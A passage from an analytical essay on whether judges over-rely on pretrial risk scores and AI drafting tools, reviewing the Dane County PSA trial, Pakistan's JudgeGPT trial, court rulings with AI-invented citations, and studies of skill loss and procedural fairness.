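A randomised trial in Dane County can show whether judges defer to risk scores on average, though not whether a judge did so for any one defendant. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the PSA for every eligible case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. A court employee assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not manipulate them. Imai and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this was the first randomised trial in real courts of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

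The original analysis covered the first 12 months of cases and counted only each person's first hearing, which left 1,891 cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge saw the score in 948 cases and did not see it in 943. Because the clerks calculated a recommendation for everyone, the researchers could also count how often the judge's decision matched a recommendation she had never seen.

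| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Signature bond, though the PSA recommended cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail, though the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| All signature bonds | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |

According to the counts, the judge agreed with the PSA in 75.5% of cases when she saw it and 70% when she did not. Seeing the score therefore accounts for only about 5.6 percentage points of the agreement, with a standard error of 2.0. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate at which judges who saw the PSA followed it.

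The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, but seeing the score changed who got them. When the PSA recommended cash bail, she imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the score and 52% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, she gave one in 85% of cases without the score and 89% with it. Among the 948 people whose scores she saw, that means roughly 28 more faced cash bail where the PSA recommended it, and 21 fewer where it recommended a signature bond. Chance could explain much of either number, but the overall rise in her agreement with the PSA is nearly three standard errors from zero.

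Imai and colleagues also found signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-scoring men. These effects partly cancelled each other out, but they seemed to widen an existing gap between the sexes. The PSA had little effect on racial differences. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

### Whether the decisions got better

In the trial, a decision counts as wrong if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, or imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. No one can directly observe the second kind of mistake, because the person never got the signature bond.

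The researchers addressed this problem by using the random assignment, which should give both groups about the same share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. If more of these people got signature bonds in one group, correspondingly fewer of them faced needless cash bail. This lets the researchers estimate how much the score changed the number of needless bail orders without knowing the total in either group.

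In Imai and colleagues' data on new crimes, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge did not have the score. With the score, 503 of 948 (53.1%) did, so needless cash bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 211 (22.4%) to 202 (21.3%), or about 1.1 points. In total, wrong decisions fell by a little under two points, which could easily be chance.

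Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics and also found that showing the score made no statistically significant difference to the judge's error rate, whether the outcome was missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

They also estimated that if the court had always followed the PSA, it would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did, with no clear improvement in identifying people who would misbehave. The team gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it was also harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it was not given the police report or the lawyers' arguments. So when this judge saw the PSA, she moved towards a tool that would have been harsher than she was and, on several measures, less accurate.

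The score may still have been useful in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the cases in which a court should show it. For new crimes, their preprint (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) recommended showing it only when both six-point scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. This policy would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

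"No significant change" is only as informative as the trial is precise. If 30% of people in each group miss court, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 × (1/943 + 1/948)) = 0.041,

or about four percentage points. If the trial found no difference at all, the true effect could still be a rise or a fall of four points, which is 40 people in every 1,000.

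Thirty per cent is close to the rates in Imai and colleagues, where 29.4% missed court and 27.7% committed a new crime. The later paper has lower rates, 18% for missing court and 25% for a new crime, which reduce the margins to about 3.5 and 3.9 points. For new violent crime, at 5%, the margin is only two points, but a rise from 5% to 7% would be a 40% increase.

The margin is even wider when both kinds of wrong decision are counted together, because the researchers have to infer needless cash bail by comparing the groups. For new crimes, the simple calculation above gives a margin of about seven points, so the true effect could be anything from a nine-point drop in wrong decisions to a rise of more than five points. Adjusting for defendants' characteristics, as Ben-Michael's team did, should narrow this range somewhat.

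Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial "reasonably powered" and rightly infer that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. If the PSA had cut missed court dates by a quarter, as Kleinberg's simulations suggested a better algorithm might, the rate would have fallen from about 30% to about 22%, and the trial would very probably have detected the drop. But it could have missed over-reliance of a few percentage points.

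Both papers also use interim data, covering about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings. The researchers submitted a final report in January 2024, and Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Arnold Ventures helped to pay for the research by Imai's team. It also funded the scientists who developed the PSA, according to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*. Since the research by Imai's team found little benefit, the funding does not seem to have biased the results in the PSA's favour.

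### What the average hides

The Dane County average could hide losses in the cases where the tool was wrong, as in the example of the invented judge and her 100 applications. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge was about eight percentage points less likely to give a signature bond after seeing the score. The score helped her if everyone denied a signature bond as a result would have committed crimes, and she over-relied on it if they would all have behaved well. The group probably included both kinds of people, and such a mixture could easily leave the overall error rate unchanged.

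In an appendix to the preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues come closer to separating these possibilities by analysing the cases according to the PSA's recommendation. They found no statistically significant evidence that the judge correctly overrode recommendations for either cash bail or a signature bond. But the PSA recommended cash bail in only 679 cases across the two groups. With a 30% outcome rate, the formula above gives a margin of about seven points for a sample of that size, so the result is weak evidence for or against over-reliance.

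Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, express the judge's response more usefully, as the probability that she switches to the tool's recommendation when she would otherwise have decided differently. The Dane County judge disagreed with the PSA in 30.1% of cases without the score and 24.5% with it. If seeing the score never led her to depart from a recommendation she would otherwise have matched, she switched in about 19% of the cases where she would have disagreed.

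This probability is well above zero, though far below what blind obedience would produce. Raji and Liu treat it as a model of automation bias, but it doesn't measure over-reliance, because some of the switches may have corrected mistakes.

They also doubt that the trial shows how judges behave once a court adopts a score for everyone. By their account, only one judge took part, and she saw the score in only half her cases. People like to decide consistently, so she may have largely ignored the score even when she had it. If so, the trial understated how much she would rely on a score that was always there. Raji and Liu also model two effects in the other direction, since a judge may respond less if the tool labels too many people high-risk or if she sees it make mistakes.

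The county later ended the half-and-half arrangement. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), a county manager, announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from January 2020 staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody. This left no comparison group without the score, so nobody can repeat the comparison there to see whether judges' reliance on the score grew.

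Another weakness of the method is that it assumes the score affects a defendant only through the judge's decision. That might not hold if the judge tells the defendant what the score recommended, as Asmus did in open court. The effect on defendants' behaviour is probably small.

### When judges override, and whether it helps

Studies elsewhere have also found that judges often depart from these tools. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* says the great majority of places using pretrial tools make the recommendations advisory. Judges frequently ignore them, so the tools have done little to reduce money bail or detention.

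In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk assessment at sentencing, meant to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often overrode its recommendations and that its influence shrank over time. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed it systematically, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This estimate is tentative because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

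The tool's shrinking influence is hard to reconcile with the common fear that judges will rely on a tool more as they get used to it, but it does not show that they were using the tool well. They may have learned where it went wrong or returned to their old habits. The pattern of overrides gives some reason to worry about habit. Age, employment and marital status predicted when judges would be more lenient than the tool advised, while Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than it advised. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this may reflect the judges' own racial bias.

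In 2025 Angelova, Dobbie and Yang published the most direct study of whether overrides help. They used the random assignment of cases to judges to compare judges' decisions with an algorithm's recommendations, and found that some judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, they searched case reports for information the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant lived out of state.

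The more successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. Adding the extra information to a model made it better at predicting the successful judges' decisions but worse at predicting the others'. This suggests that the successful judges used the information more systematically, but a sample of only 62 judges is too small to prove it.

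If this is right, telling judges to use more independent judgement would improve some judges' decisions and make others' worse. Courts would do better to find out which facts justify overriding the score.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues casts some doubt on the view that scores barely matter. It combined 22 observational studies and found that using risk tools was associated with lower incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small, but it would lower a 50% incarceration rate to about 39%. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen's team rated the strength of the evidence as low.

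### Early laboratory results

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know what happened to every defendant. The two that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rely on date from 2019 and did not test judges at work. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend and then showed them an algorithm's advice. Participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases. This figure may be low because people are reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given, which would not apply to a judge who reads the score first.

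Green and Chen compared people who saw an algorithm's prediction with people who did not. Those who saw it made more accurate predictions, though they still did worse than the algorithm alone. They also wrongly predicted trouble less often than the other group, for both Black and white defendants. But when defendants were high-risk, their responses to the advice differed by race, which overall accuracy would not show.

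Both results suggest that people use advice too little, at least on average. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment would have done better by copying the algorithm every time, but in Dane County, copying the PSA would have led to more needless cash bail. How much someone should rely on a score depends on whether it is better than their own judgement, which varied between these studies.

### Whether the evidence rules out over-reliance

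Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that the frequent overrides, the trial's null result and the tool's fading influence in Virginia should ease fears, especially among lawyers, that the technology is causing automation bias. They accept that researchers need to follow judges for longer, and that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

The evidence refutes the claim that judges stop thinking once they see a score, but it does not rule out that a judge who would have decided correctly alone sometimes defers to a wrong score. This could happen even if overrides are frequent, since a judge might reject the PSA whenever she feels sure and still accept it too readily in close cases. The Dane County trial could not exclude this because it had too few cases and the correct decision was known for only some of them. For the tools studied so far, though, judges seem at least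 as likely to ignore sound advice as to rely too heavily on the score.

None of this evidence transfers easily to AI that drafts text. A PSA printout gives the judge a few numbers and a recommendation. She still has to read the police account, hear the lawyers and explain her decision. If the score surprises her, she can compare it with the criminal history printed on the same document. An AI-drafted judgment also gives her a version of the facts and reasons for the result, which take her longer to check.

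A judge who is given a risk score can still read the police account, even if a low score makes her read it less carefully, whereas an AI summary can leave that account out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review excluded research on document generation and legal search, so its reassuring conclusion applies to risk scores and not to language model assistants.

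## What happens when AI summarises the file and drafts the decision

When a judge starts from an AI summary and an AI draft, her remaining work looks a lot like editing. There is little evidence on whether this makes her decisions worse. The main field trial measured how many cases courts finished, but not how many of the AI's mistakes judges accepted.

### How a draft can settle a case early

Suppose the file on the invented defendant charged with letting a fraud ring use his bank account contains bank records, a police interview and forty pages of messages with the man who recruited him. In a few of the messages, the defendant asks whether the work is legal, and the recruiter sends him something that looks like an employment contract.

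An AI summary accurately includes the fact that he gave his bank card to a stranger in return for money, but it leaves out the messages. A draft judgment based on the summary then defines the issues. It is mostly about whether he handed over the card and took the money, both of which he admits, with one sentence on whether he knew about the fraud. It also provides the first reasons, perhaps that any adult would have been suspicious. The judge corrects a date, softens an adjective and adds a precedent. These changes feel like scrutiny, but she makes them without going back to the messages.

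Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, a column for the Thomson Reuters Institute, calls starting from an AI draft the "First Draft Trap". Citing research on anchoring, he argues that someone who does this has already made the most important decision of the project, because the draft brings its own framing and theory of the case. He suggests first asking the AI for three different framings, each with its best argument and worst weakness, and telling it not to write a draft yet. Martin heads a legal AI company and writes about lawyers, and he reports no test of the trap or the remedy.

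A judge is better protected than Martin's lawyer in one way, because she has usually heard both sides before she sees a draft, and the defence will have mentioned the messages. But an opponent attacks a lawyer's bad framing before the court decides, whereas the parties do not normally see a judge's draft until it is issued as the judgment.

Two experiments test parts of this sequence. One varied whether readers saw a summary, but the readers were law students. The other gave sitting judges an AI assistant and recorded what they asked it to do, but did not vary which facts a summary included or how a draft framed the issues.

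### Summaries that made no difference

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students three complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit in the United States. They randomly assigned each student to work without AI, with a one-sentence AI summary, with AI highlighting, or with both. The highlighting shaded each word according to how much it had influenced the model's summary. Students answered factual questions about the complaint and then said whether the plaintiff should win, and why.

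Highlighting cut the time students needed by about 30%, with no measured loss of quality. Summaries changed neither speed nor quality. Students who had both were faster than those without AI, but the gain was smaller than with highlighting alone.

The summaries had no effect even though they were one-sided. One said "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race", which states an allegation as fact. Reading that sentence might have led students to rate the plaintiff's case more highly. The researchers asked students who should win partly to detect such distortion, and they report no change in their quality measures. However, a complaint already tells only the plaintiff's side, and every student had the complaint on the screen, so a summary that repeated it added very little.

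The experiment also did not test reliance on bad summaries. Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready for publication. Of the 100 complaints they chose from, 58 met that standard, and nine had summaries that neither attorney thought were good enough. The students also had the whole complaint open next to the questions, and the questions led them to consult it. A judge with a two-page summary of an 800-page file, by contrast, has a strong reason not to open the file.

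Highlighting might help a judge check a summary. In an earlier study that Nielsen and colleagues describe, Norkute and colleagues timed two legally trained employees reviewing AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting of the same kind cut the average review from 148 seconds to 83, and the reviewers said it made them trust the summaries more. When a summary contains a false statement, the shading is useful because it points to the text the statement was based on. It is less useful for finding omissions, because a passage the model did not use is likely to stay unshaded. In the fraud case, the highlighting could direct the judge to the bank records and away from the messages.

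Averages may also hide differences between readers. Nielsen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Choi and Schwarcz gave students a language model for law exams. The model helped weaker students more than stronger ones, and Choi and Schwarcz suggested that it might even hurt the best. If judges respond the same way, a court's decisions could improve on average while those of its most careful judges got worse.

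Thomson Reuters supplied the summarising tool, which it uses commercially, and two of the researchers. ETH Zurich paid for the experiment, and a contract guaranteed the researchers' freedom to publish.

### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Its trial courts held about 82% of the country's 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the judiciary there to build JudgeGPT, an assistant for trial judges, and tested it on 1,559 volunteers, about half of the country's trial judges. (The tool has no connection with the paper called *JudgeGPT* by Ferrari and colleagues.)

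The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Start of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | March 2024 (487 judges), September 2024 (492), February 2025 (218) |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February 2025 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | February 2025 |

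The groups are unequal because the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, wanted more of them to have the tool and the targeted course.

JudgeGPT combines a search system with OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. The researchers divided 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes into passages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When a judge types a question, the system chooses search terms, ranks the passages by how well their keywords match, and adds the ten best to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the sources. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases the search supplied.

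This design protects judges better against invented cases than against missing ones. A judge who doubts a citation can open it. But a keyword search may rank a relevant precedent too low if it uses different words, and the footnotes would not show her that the case exists. The model can also misread a genuine passage, which she will discover only if she reads the passage herself.

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with assignments and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The generic course also had six lectures. It covered legal research tools, machine learning and AI bias, but did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT.

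Training had a large effect on use. Judges assigned to targeted training logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, which had no access. Judges assigned to generic training logged in about ten more times and sent about 25 more prompts than the control group.

Many control judges also used AI, though. In the follow-up survey, 55% said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week, presumably through public chatbots. A detection tool classified about 15% of the text in the control group's opinions as AI-generated. The trial therefore compares a purpose-built assistant with whatever judges had found for themselves, and any harm common to both would not show up as a difference between the groups.

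### What the judges asked for

Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to sort the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT by purpose. The average judge sought information about the law in about 55% of her conversations. In 17%, she had already made the decision and wanted the AI to carry out a specified task, such as correcting the grammar of an order. In 18%, she asked the AI to decide, reason or write an opinion with little guidance beyond the facts.

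One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business. One said his brother had taken over the business, and the brother replied that he had set it up himself on their father's land. The judge then asked how the case should be decided. Requests like this for help with the outcome of a particular case made up about 8% of the average judge's conversations.

Users held about 135,000 conversations with JudgeGPT between March 2024 and May 2026. If the 18 per cent share applied to all of them, users would have delegated substance around 24,000 times. This figure is rough because heavy users may have delegated more or less often than light users.

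The logs do not show how many of these requests led to over-reliance. The sorting used only the judges' prompts, so it could not establish whether JudgeGPT's answers were right or what the judges did with them. For example, a judge might ask for a ruling, find the reasoning poor and decide the other way, and the conversation would still count as delegation. If a judge asked about a filing deadline, accepted a wrong answer and dismissed a valid claim, the conversation would count as a request for information, despite the harm it caused.

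Judges rarely used JudgeGPT to summarise. Summaries and questions about a document the judge had pasted in made up about 4% of the average judge's conversations, compared with 15% for drafting new text and 17% for improving existing text. The trial therefore tested the use of JudgeGPT for legal questions and writing help, and offers very little evidence about judges who read an AI summary in place of the file.

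Targeted training shifted judges' use of AI towards improving text and summarising, and away from general legal questions, where the course had warned that invented answers were most likely. Mehmood and colleagues regard these as safer uses. That seems right for improving text, since the judge can compare the edited version with their own draft. It is less clear for summaries, which may omit material from the file.

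### Whether courts finished more cases

The trial's best-known result is that courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues calculated the share of each district's judges assigned to the first targeted course, in March 2024. They compared changes in the number of resolved cases between districts with higher and lower shares.

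They estimate that raising the share from zero to 100% would add 9,239 resolved cases a year. The median district's share was about 20%, which gives 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201. Judges with access to JudgeGPT did not report longer hours or a heavier workload.

This evidence is weaker than the random assignment of 1,559 judges suggests, because it does not compare the trial's three groups. The generic and control groups did not start their courses until February 2025, and the case data end in December 2024. It compares districts instead, and a district's share depended partly on how many of its judges had volunteered. The researchers found no significant differences between high-share and low-share districts before the trial, but judges who volunteer for an evening course may work in courts that were about to change anyway.

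The results also cover only one year, which was unusual. Pakistan's courts closed 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024. The method removes the national average from each year's figures, but it would not remove a surge that happened to be larger in districts with more trained judges.

The size of the effect is hard to believe too. An average district has about 20 judges, so if 20% are trained, those four judges would each have to account for about 450 extra cases. Judges in the trial said they decided roughly 120 cases a month, so that is almost a third of a year's work. Yet over their first 40 weeks, judges with targeted training sent JudgeGPT only a little more than 200 prompts each on average, so it would have had to produce about two extra decisions per prompt. Judges may have reused JudgeGPT's templates, and many trial court orders are short, but the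 tool probably does not explain the whole increase.

Another reason for doubt is that one table gives the share of trained judges an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share cannot be larger than 1. This may be a labelling mistake, but if those values went into the main calculation, a few extreme districts could have driven the result. It is somewhat reassuring that the estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time. When they used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of the share, the full version of the estimate was just under two standard errors from zero.

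The researchers calculate that JudgeGPT saved $38.50 for every dollar spent. They valued the extra cases at the salaries of the judges who would otherwise have been needed to decide them. The savings depend entirely on the estimate of extra cases, and the running costs exclude the labour of building and supporting the tool.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* says that most of the gains disappear without training. The trial supports this for use of the tool, but not for the number of cases resolved, because the analysis of court output covered only judges who received targeted training.

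### Whether the decisions were as good

Appeals fell slightly in districts with more trained judges. The average was about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and having 20% of judges trained lowered this by less than 0.2. The drop was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes. The figures cover only appeals within the trial courts in the same year. High Court rulings may take years, so the figures exclude mistakes that only a higher court would correct.

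To measure quality more directly, Mehmood and colleagues collected about 4,000 opinions that judges wrote before and after the courses. A GPT model compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge, with no indication of which was which, and chose the better one. Its criteria included clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group.

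This result is statistically weak because it covers only 259 judges, and the researchers' most conservative test cannot rule out that JudgeGPT had no effect on quality. The 42% is also odd, since it implies that the control judges' later opinions were usually no better than their earlier ones. Part of the gap may therefore come from something that happened in the control group.

The judges also chose which opinions to submit for their courses. A judge who had just spent three weeks learning to write with JudgeGPT might well choose an opinion that showed the tool working well, and few people would submit one they suspected was wrong.

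The scoring is also not very exact. Two Pakistani lawyers each read 90 pairs of opinions. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the GPT model about which opinion was better 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement, so both rates are fairly low, and even experienced readers often disagree about quality.

A more basic problem is that neither the lawyers nor the model had the case files. They could judge whether an opinion presented its facts clearly, but not whether it left any out. In the fraud case, a polished judgment that never mentioned the messages might score higher than a clumsy one that dealt with them properly. Quality scores could therefore rise while decisions became less accurate.

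The paper is inconsistent about judges who had access to JudgeGPT but no targeted training. According to its ethics appendix, access alone may reduce the quality of opinions, but in its results this group scored higher on quality than the control group. The estimate is far too imprecise to mean much. Neither the appendix's claim nor this result should influence a court deciding whether to buy an AI assistant without training judges to use it.

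The trial did not measure over-reliance because its researchers, like those in the Harvard experiment, did not give judges drafts with known errors. There is decent evidence that judges will use an assistant if they receive training, weaker evidence that it speeds up courts, and almost no evidence about whether judges rely on it too much.

The Decoder suggests that the gains are a minimum, because newer models write better and invent less than the GPT-4 models behind JudgeGPT. The newer models probably do make fewer mistakes, but judges could grow more complacent as the tools improve and may then be less likely to catch each remaining mistake. Whether the total harm falls depends on which effect is larger.

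### Rulings with invented content

Some judges have issued rulings that contained AI fabrications. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public education. The original order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

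Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, released that October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, without permission and against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from information on the public docket. Each judge said his chambers had released an early draft before the usual review, and each described new safeguards.

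If these accounts are right, neither case is a clear example of automation bias in a judge. Neither judge says that he compared the AI's text with the sources and trusted the AI. In each case, a junior member of staff relied on the tool, and the order was published without the check that should have caught the mistakes. But a federal judge is responsible for an order issued in his name, and it is unclear from the letters how closely either judge had read his order.

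A case from Andhra Pradesh, in India, is closer to the classic commission error. A junior civil judge there cited four judgments that did not exist in a 2025 ruling on a property dispute. The judge had used an AI tool personally and had not looked up the cases. The judge told the state's High Court that this was a first attempt at using such a tool and that the citations had seemed genuine. The High Court let the order stand because it considered the legal reasoning correct, but in 2026 India's Supreme Court took a much harsher view of relying on invented judgments.

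The High Court's response complicates the counting of errors. If the order was correct in law, the false citations did not change who won, but they still misled the parties about why. An invented precedent and a wrong result are separate errors because a ruling can contain either without the other.

These incidents show that fabricated content can get past a court's checks, but not how often it does. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many rulings AI helped to write, which courts do not usually record. Surveys of judges cannot supply that number, because some judges do not know what their staff do. Neals said he did not know what his intern was doing.

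The number of known cases is also incomplete, because some AI errors are harder to detect than others. An invented citation is about the easiest to prove. In all three cases, people on the losing side had a reason to look up the citations and found nothing. If the error had instead been a wrong assessment of a witness or an overlooked document, the losing party could have complained that the judge was wrong, as losing parties often do, but would have had no obvious reason to suspect software. Public incidents are therefore mostly fabrications, even if omissions are more common.

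### Loss of skill

Skill loss is a decline in a person's unaided ability after working with automated help. It matters because every proposal for human review assumes that the reviewer could have done the work herself. Satterthwaite and Justice Kyrou fear that judges will lose this ability, and Martin says the same of lawyers who begin every task by asking AI for a draft, but none of them offers measurements.

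Some of the best-known measurements come from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at procedures done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the centres adopted the AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. Unlike the JudgeGPT trial, though, it measured unaided performance.

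Airline pilots are a closer comparison for legal reasoning. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a flight simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up fairly well despite years of automated flying. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and working out what to do next. If this carries over to courts, judges' ability to notice that a file raises a different issue from the one in the draft would fade before their ability to write a fluent paragraph.

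This is only an inference. A doctor looking for growths repeats one visual task many times a week and may have AI help each time. A judge does many different tasks and regularly hears competing arguments from the parties' lawyers. She also has to practise some skills without AI, such as questioning a witness.

Most judges in the Pakistani trial probably did not use JudgeGPT enough to lose much skill. In May 2026 only 234 of its 1,531 registered users logged in, and they averaged about five conversations each. The risk is greater where software drafts the judgment in every case of a certain kind, as Taiwan's system would for drink-driving. It may be greatest for new judges and clerks, who could start using AI drafts before learning to write a judgment without one. A before-and-after study like the one in Poland would not detect this problem, because they would have no earlier level of skill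 to compare with.

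## Whether AI assistance makes decisions less responsive to the parties

A decision can be responsive to the parties in three separate ways: it may answer what they said, they may have had a chance to address whatever influenced it, and they may feel that someone heard them.

AI can affect one of these without affecting the others. In the fraud case, the defendant's messages show him asking whether the work was legal. If the judge never mentions the messages in her judgment, she fails to answer him, even if she was patient and he left the hearing satisfied. She might instead discuss the messages at length, but also ask a chatbot how fraud rings usually recruit people and be convinced by its reply that he must have known. He could not dispute the reply, because he never learned of it.

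### The right to be heard and the duty to give reasons

Lawyers call the right to be heard *audi alteram partem*, Latin for "hear the other side". Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, quote Peter Cane's textbook account of a fair hearing in administrative law. Each party may present a case and question witnesses. The decision must rest only on material available to the parties, so that they could answer it. The decision-maker must also give reasons that take proper account of the evidence and address the parties' arguments.

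These duties protect the parties' chance to respond and their claim to an answer, but a decision-maker can meet them even if the losing party does not feel heard. Suttle and Lillis note that the right to be heard has two justifications. Modern lawyers usually treat it as a matter of fairness to each party, but its classical roots also include the idea that someone who hears both sides is more likely to decide correctly. On the second view, a summary that omits an argument does harm even if the party never finds out.

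It is less clear which material the parties must be able to answer. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review of the British evidence for the Nuffield Foundation, describes a tax tribunal judge who in September 2025 became the first in England and Wales to confirm using Microsoft's Copilot in a reported decision. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents and did all the evaluation personally. If such a summary leaves out one side's best document, only someone who sees the summary can point that out. A judge could still reasonably think the summary gives the parties nothing to answer, because it adds no new evidence. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) bases a right to explanations of courtroom AI on the parties' need to contest it.

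AI also complicates the duty to give reasons. In his lecture comparing AI and human judges, Eric Posner said that a model produces plausible legal arguments, but these may not be what led to its answer, UChicago News reports. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even a model that accurately predicted a good judge's decision would do so from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Posner makes a similar point about human judges, whose published justification for a ruling often differs from how they reached it. Still, a judge who adopts an AI draft could publish reasons that address every argument without describing how either she or the model reached the result.

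### Following precedent and ignoring sympathy

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested what influences a model's decisions by changing the facts of a case and checking whether the result changed. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the simulated war crimes appeal from Posner's lecture, which other researchers had already tested on 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which differed in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

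Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the professional judges. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a post that the Claude chatbot drafted from their paper and they lightly edited, the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts but dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

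The comparison included only 31 judges across four versions, about eight per version, so the size of the sympathy effect among them is uncertain. Posner's later choice-of-law study, in which the models applied the rules more reliably than the judges did, is consistent with the earlier result.

Some see this indifference to sympathy as a virtue. A defendant should not win an appeal for being likeable, and people whom judges dislike have the most to gain from a judge who ignores sympathy. Posner and Saran see it as a loss, because experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule when applying it strictly would be unjust. If those judges are better at judging than students are, a model that decides like a student lacks some of what makes them better. The post that Claude drafted suggested that AI could be valuable where emotion might cloud judgement, but Posner and Saran added in brackets that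 they doubt there are many such cases.

Their argument depends on experienced judges being better than students at this task, which the experiment did not test. Responsiveness depends more on whether the law gives weight to the circumstance that the model ignored. If a defendant's appealing background has no bearing on a legal question, a court can ignore it without denying him anything he was entitled to. At sentencing, remorse or the care of a young child may count in law, and a tool that dismissed them would make a legal error as well as fail to respond to the defendant. The war crimes appeal cannot show whether GPT-4o would dismiss such factors at sentencing.

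Language models do sometimes respond to emotion. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors with different backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. Defendants' emotional statements could help or hurt them, and the simulated jurors tended to keep their early impressions. The jurors' ideology and affinities also shaped their decisions. A court that wants a tool unaffected by sympathy therefore cannot assume it has one just because GPT-4o ignored sympathy in one appeal.

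### The advantage of a better advocate

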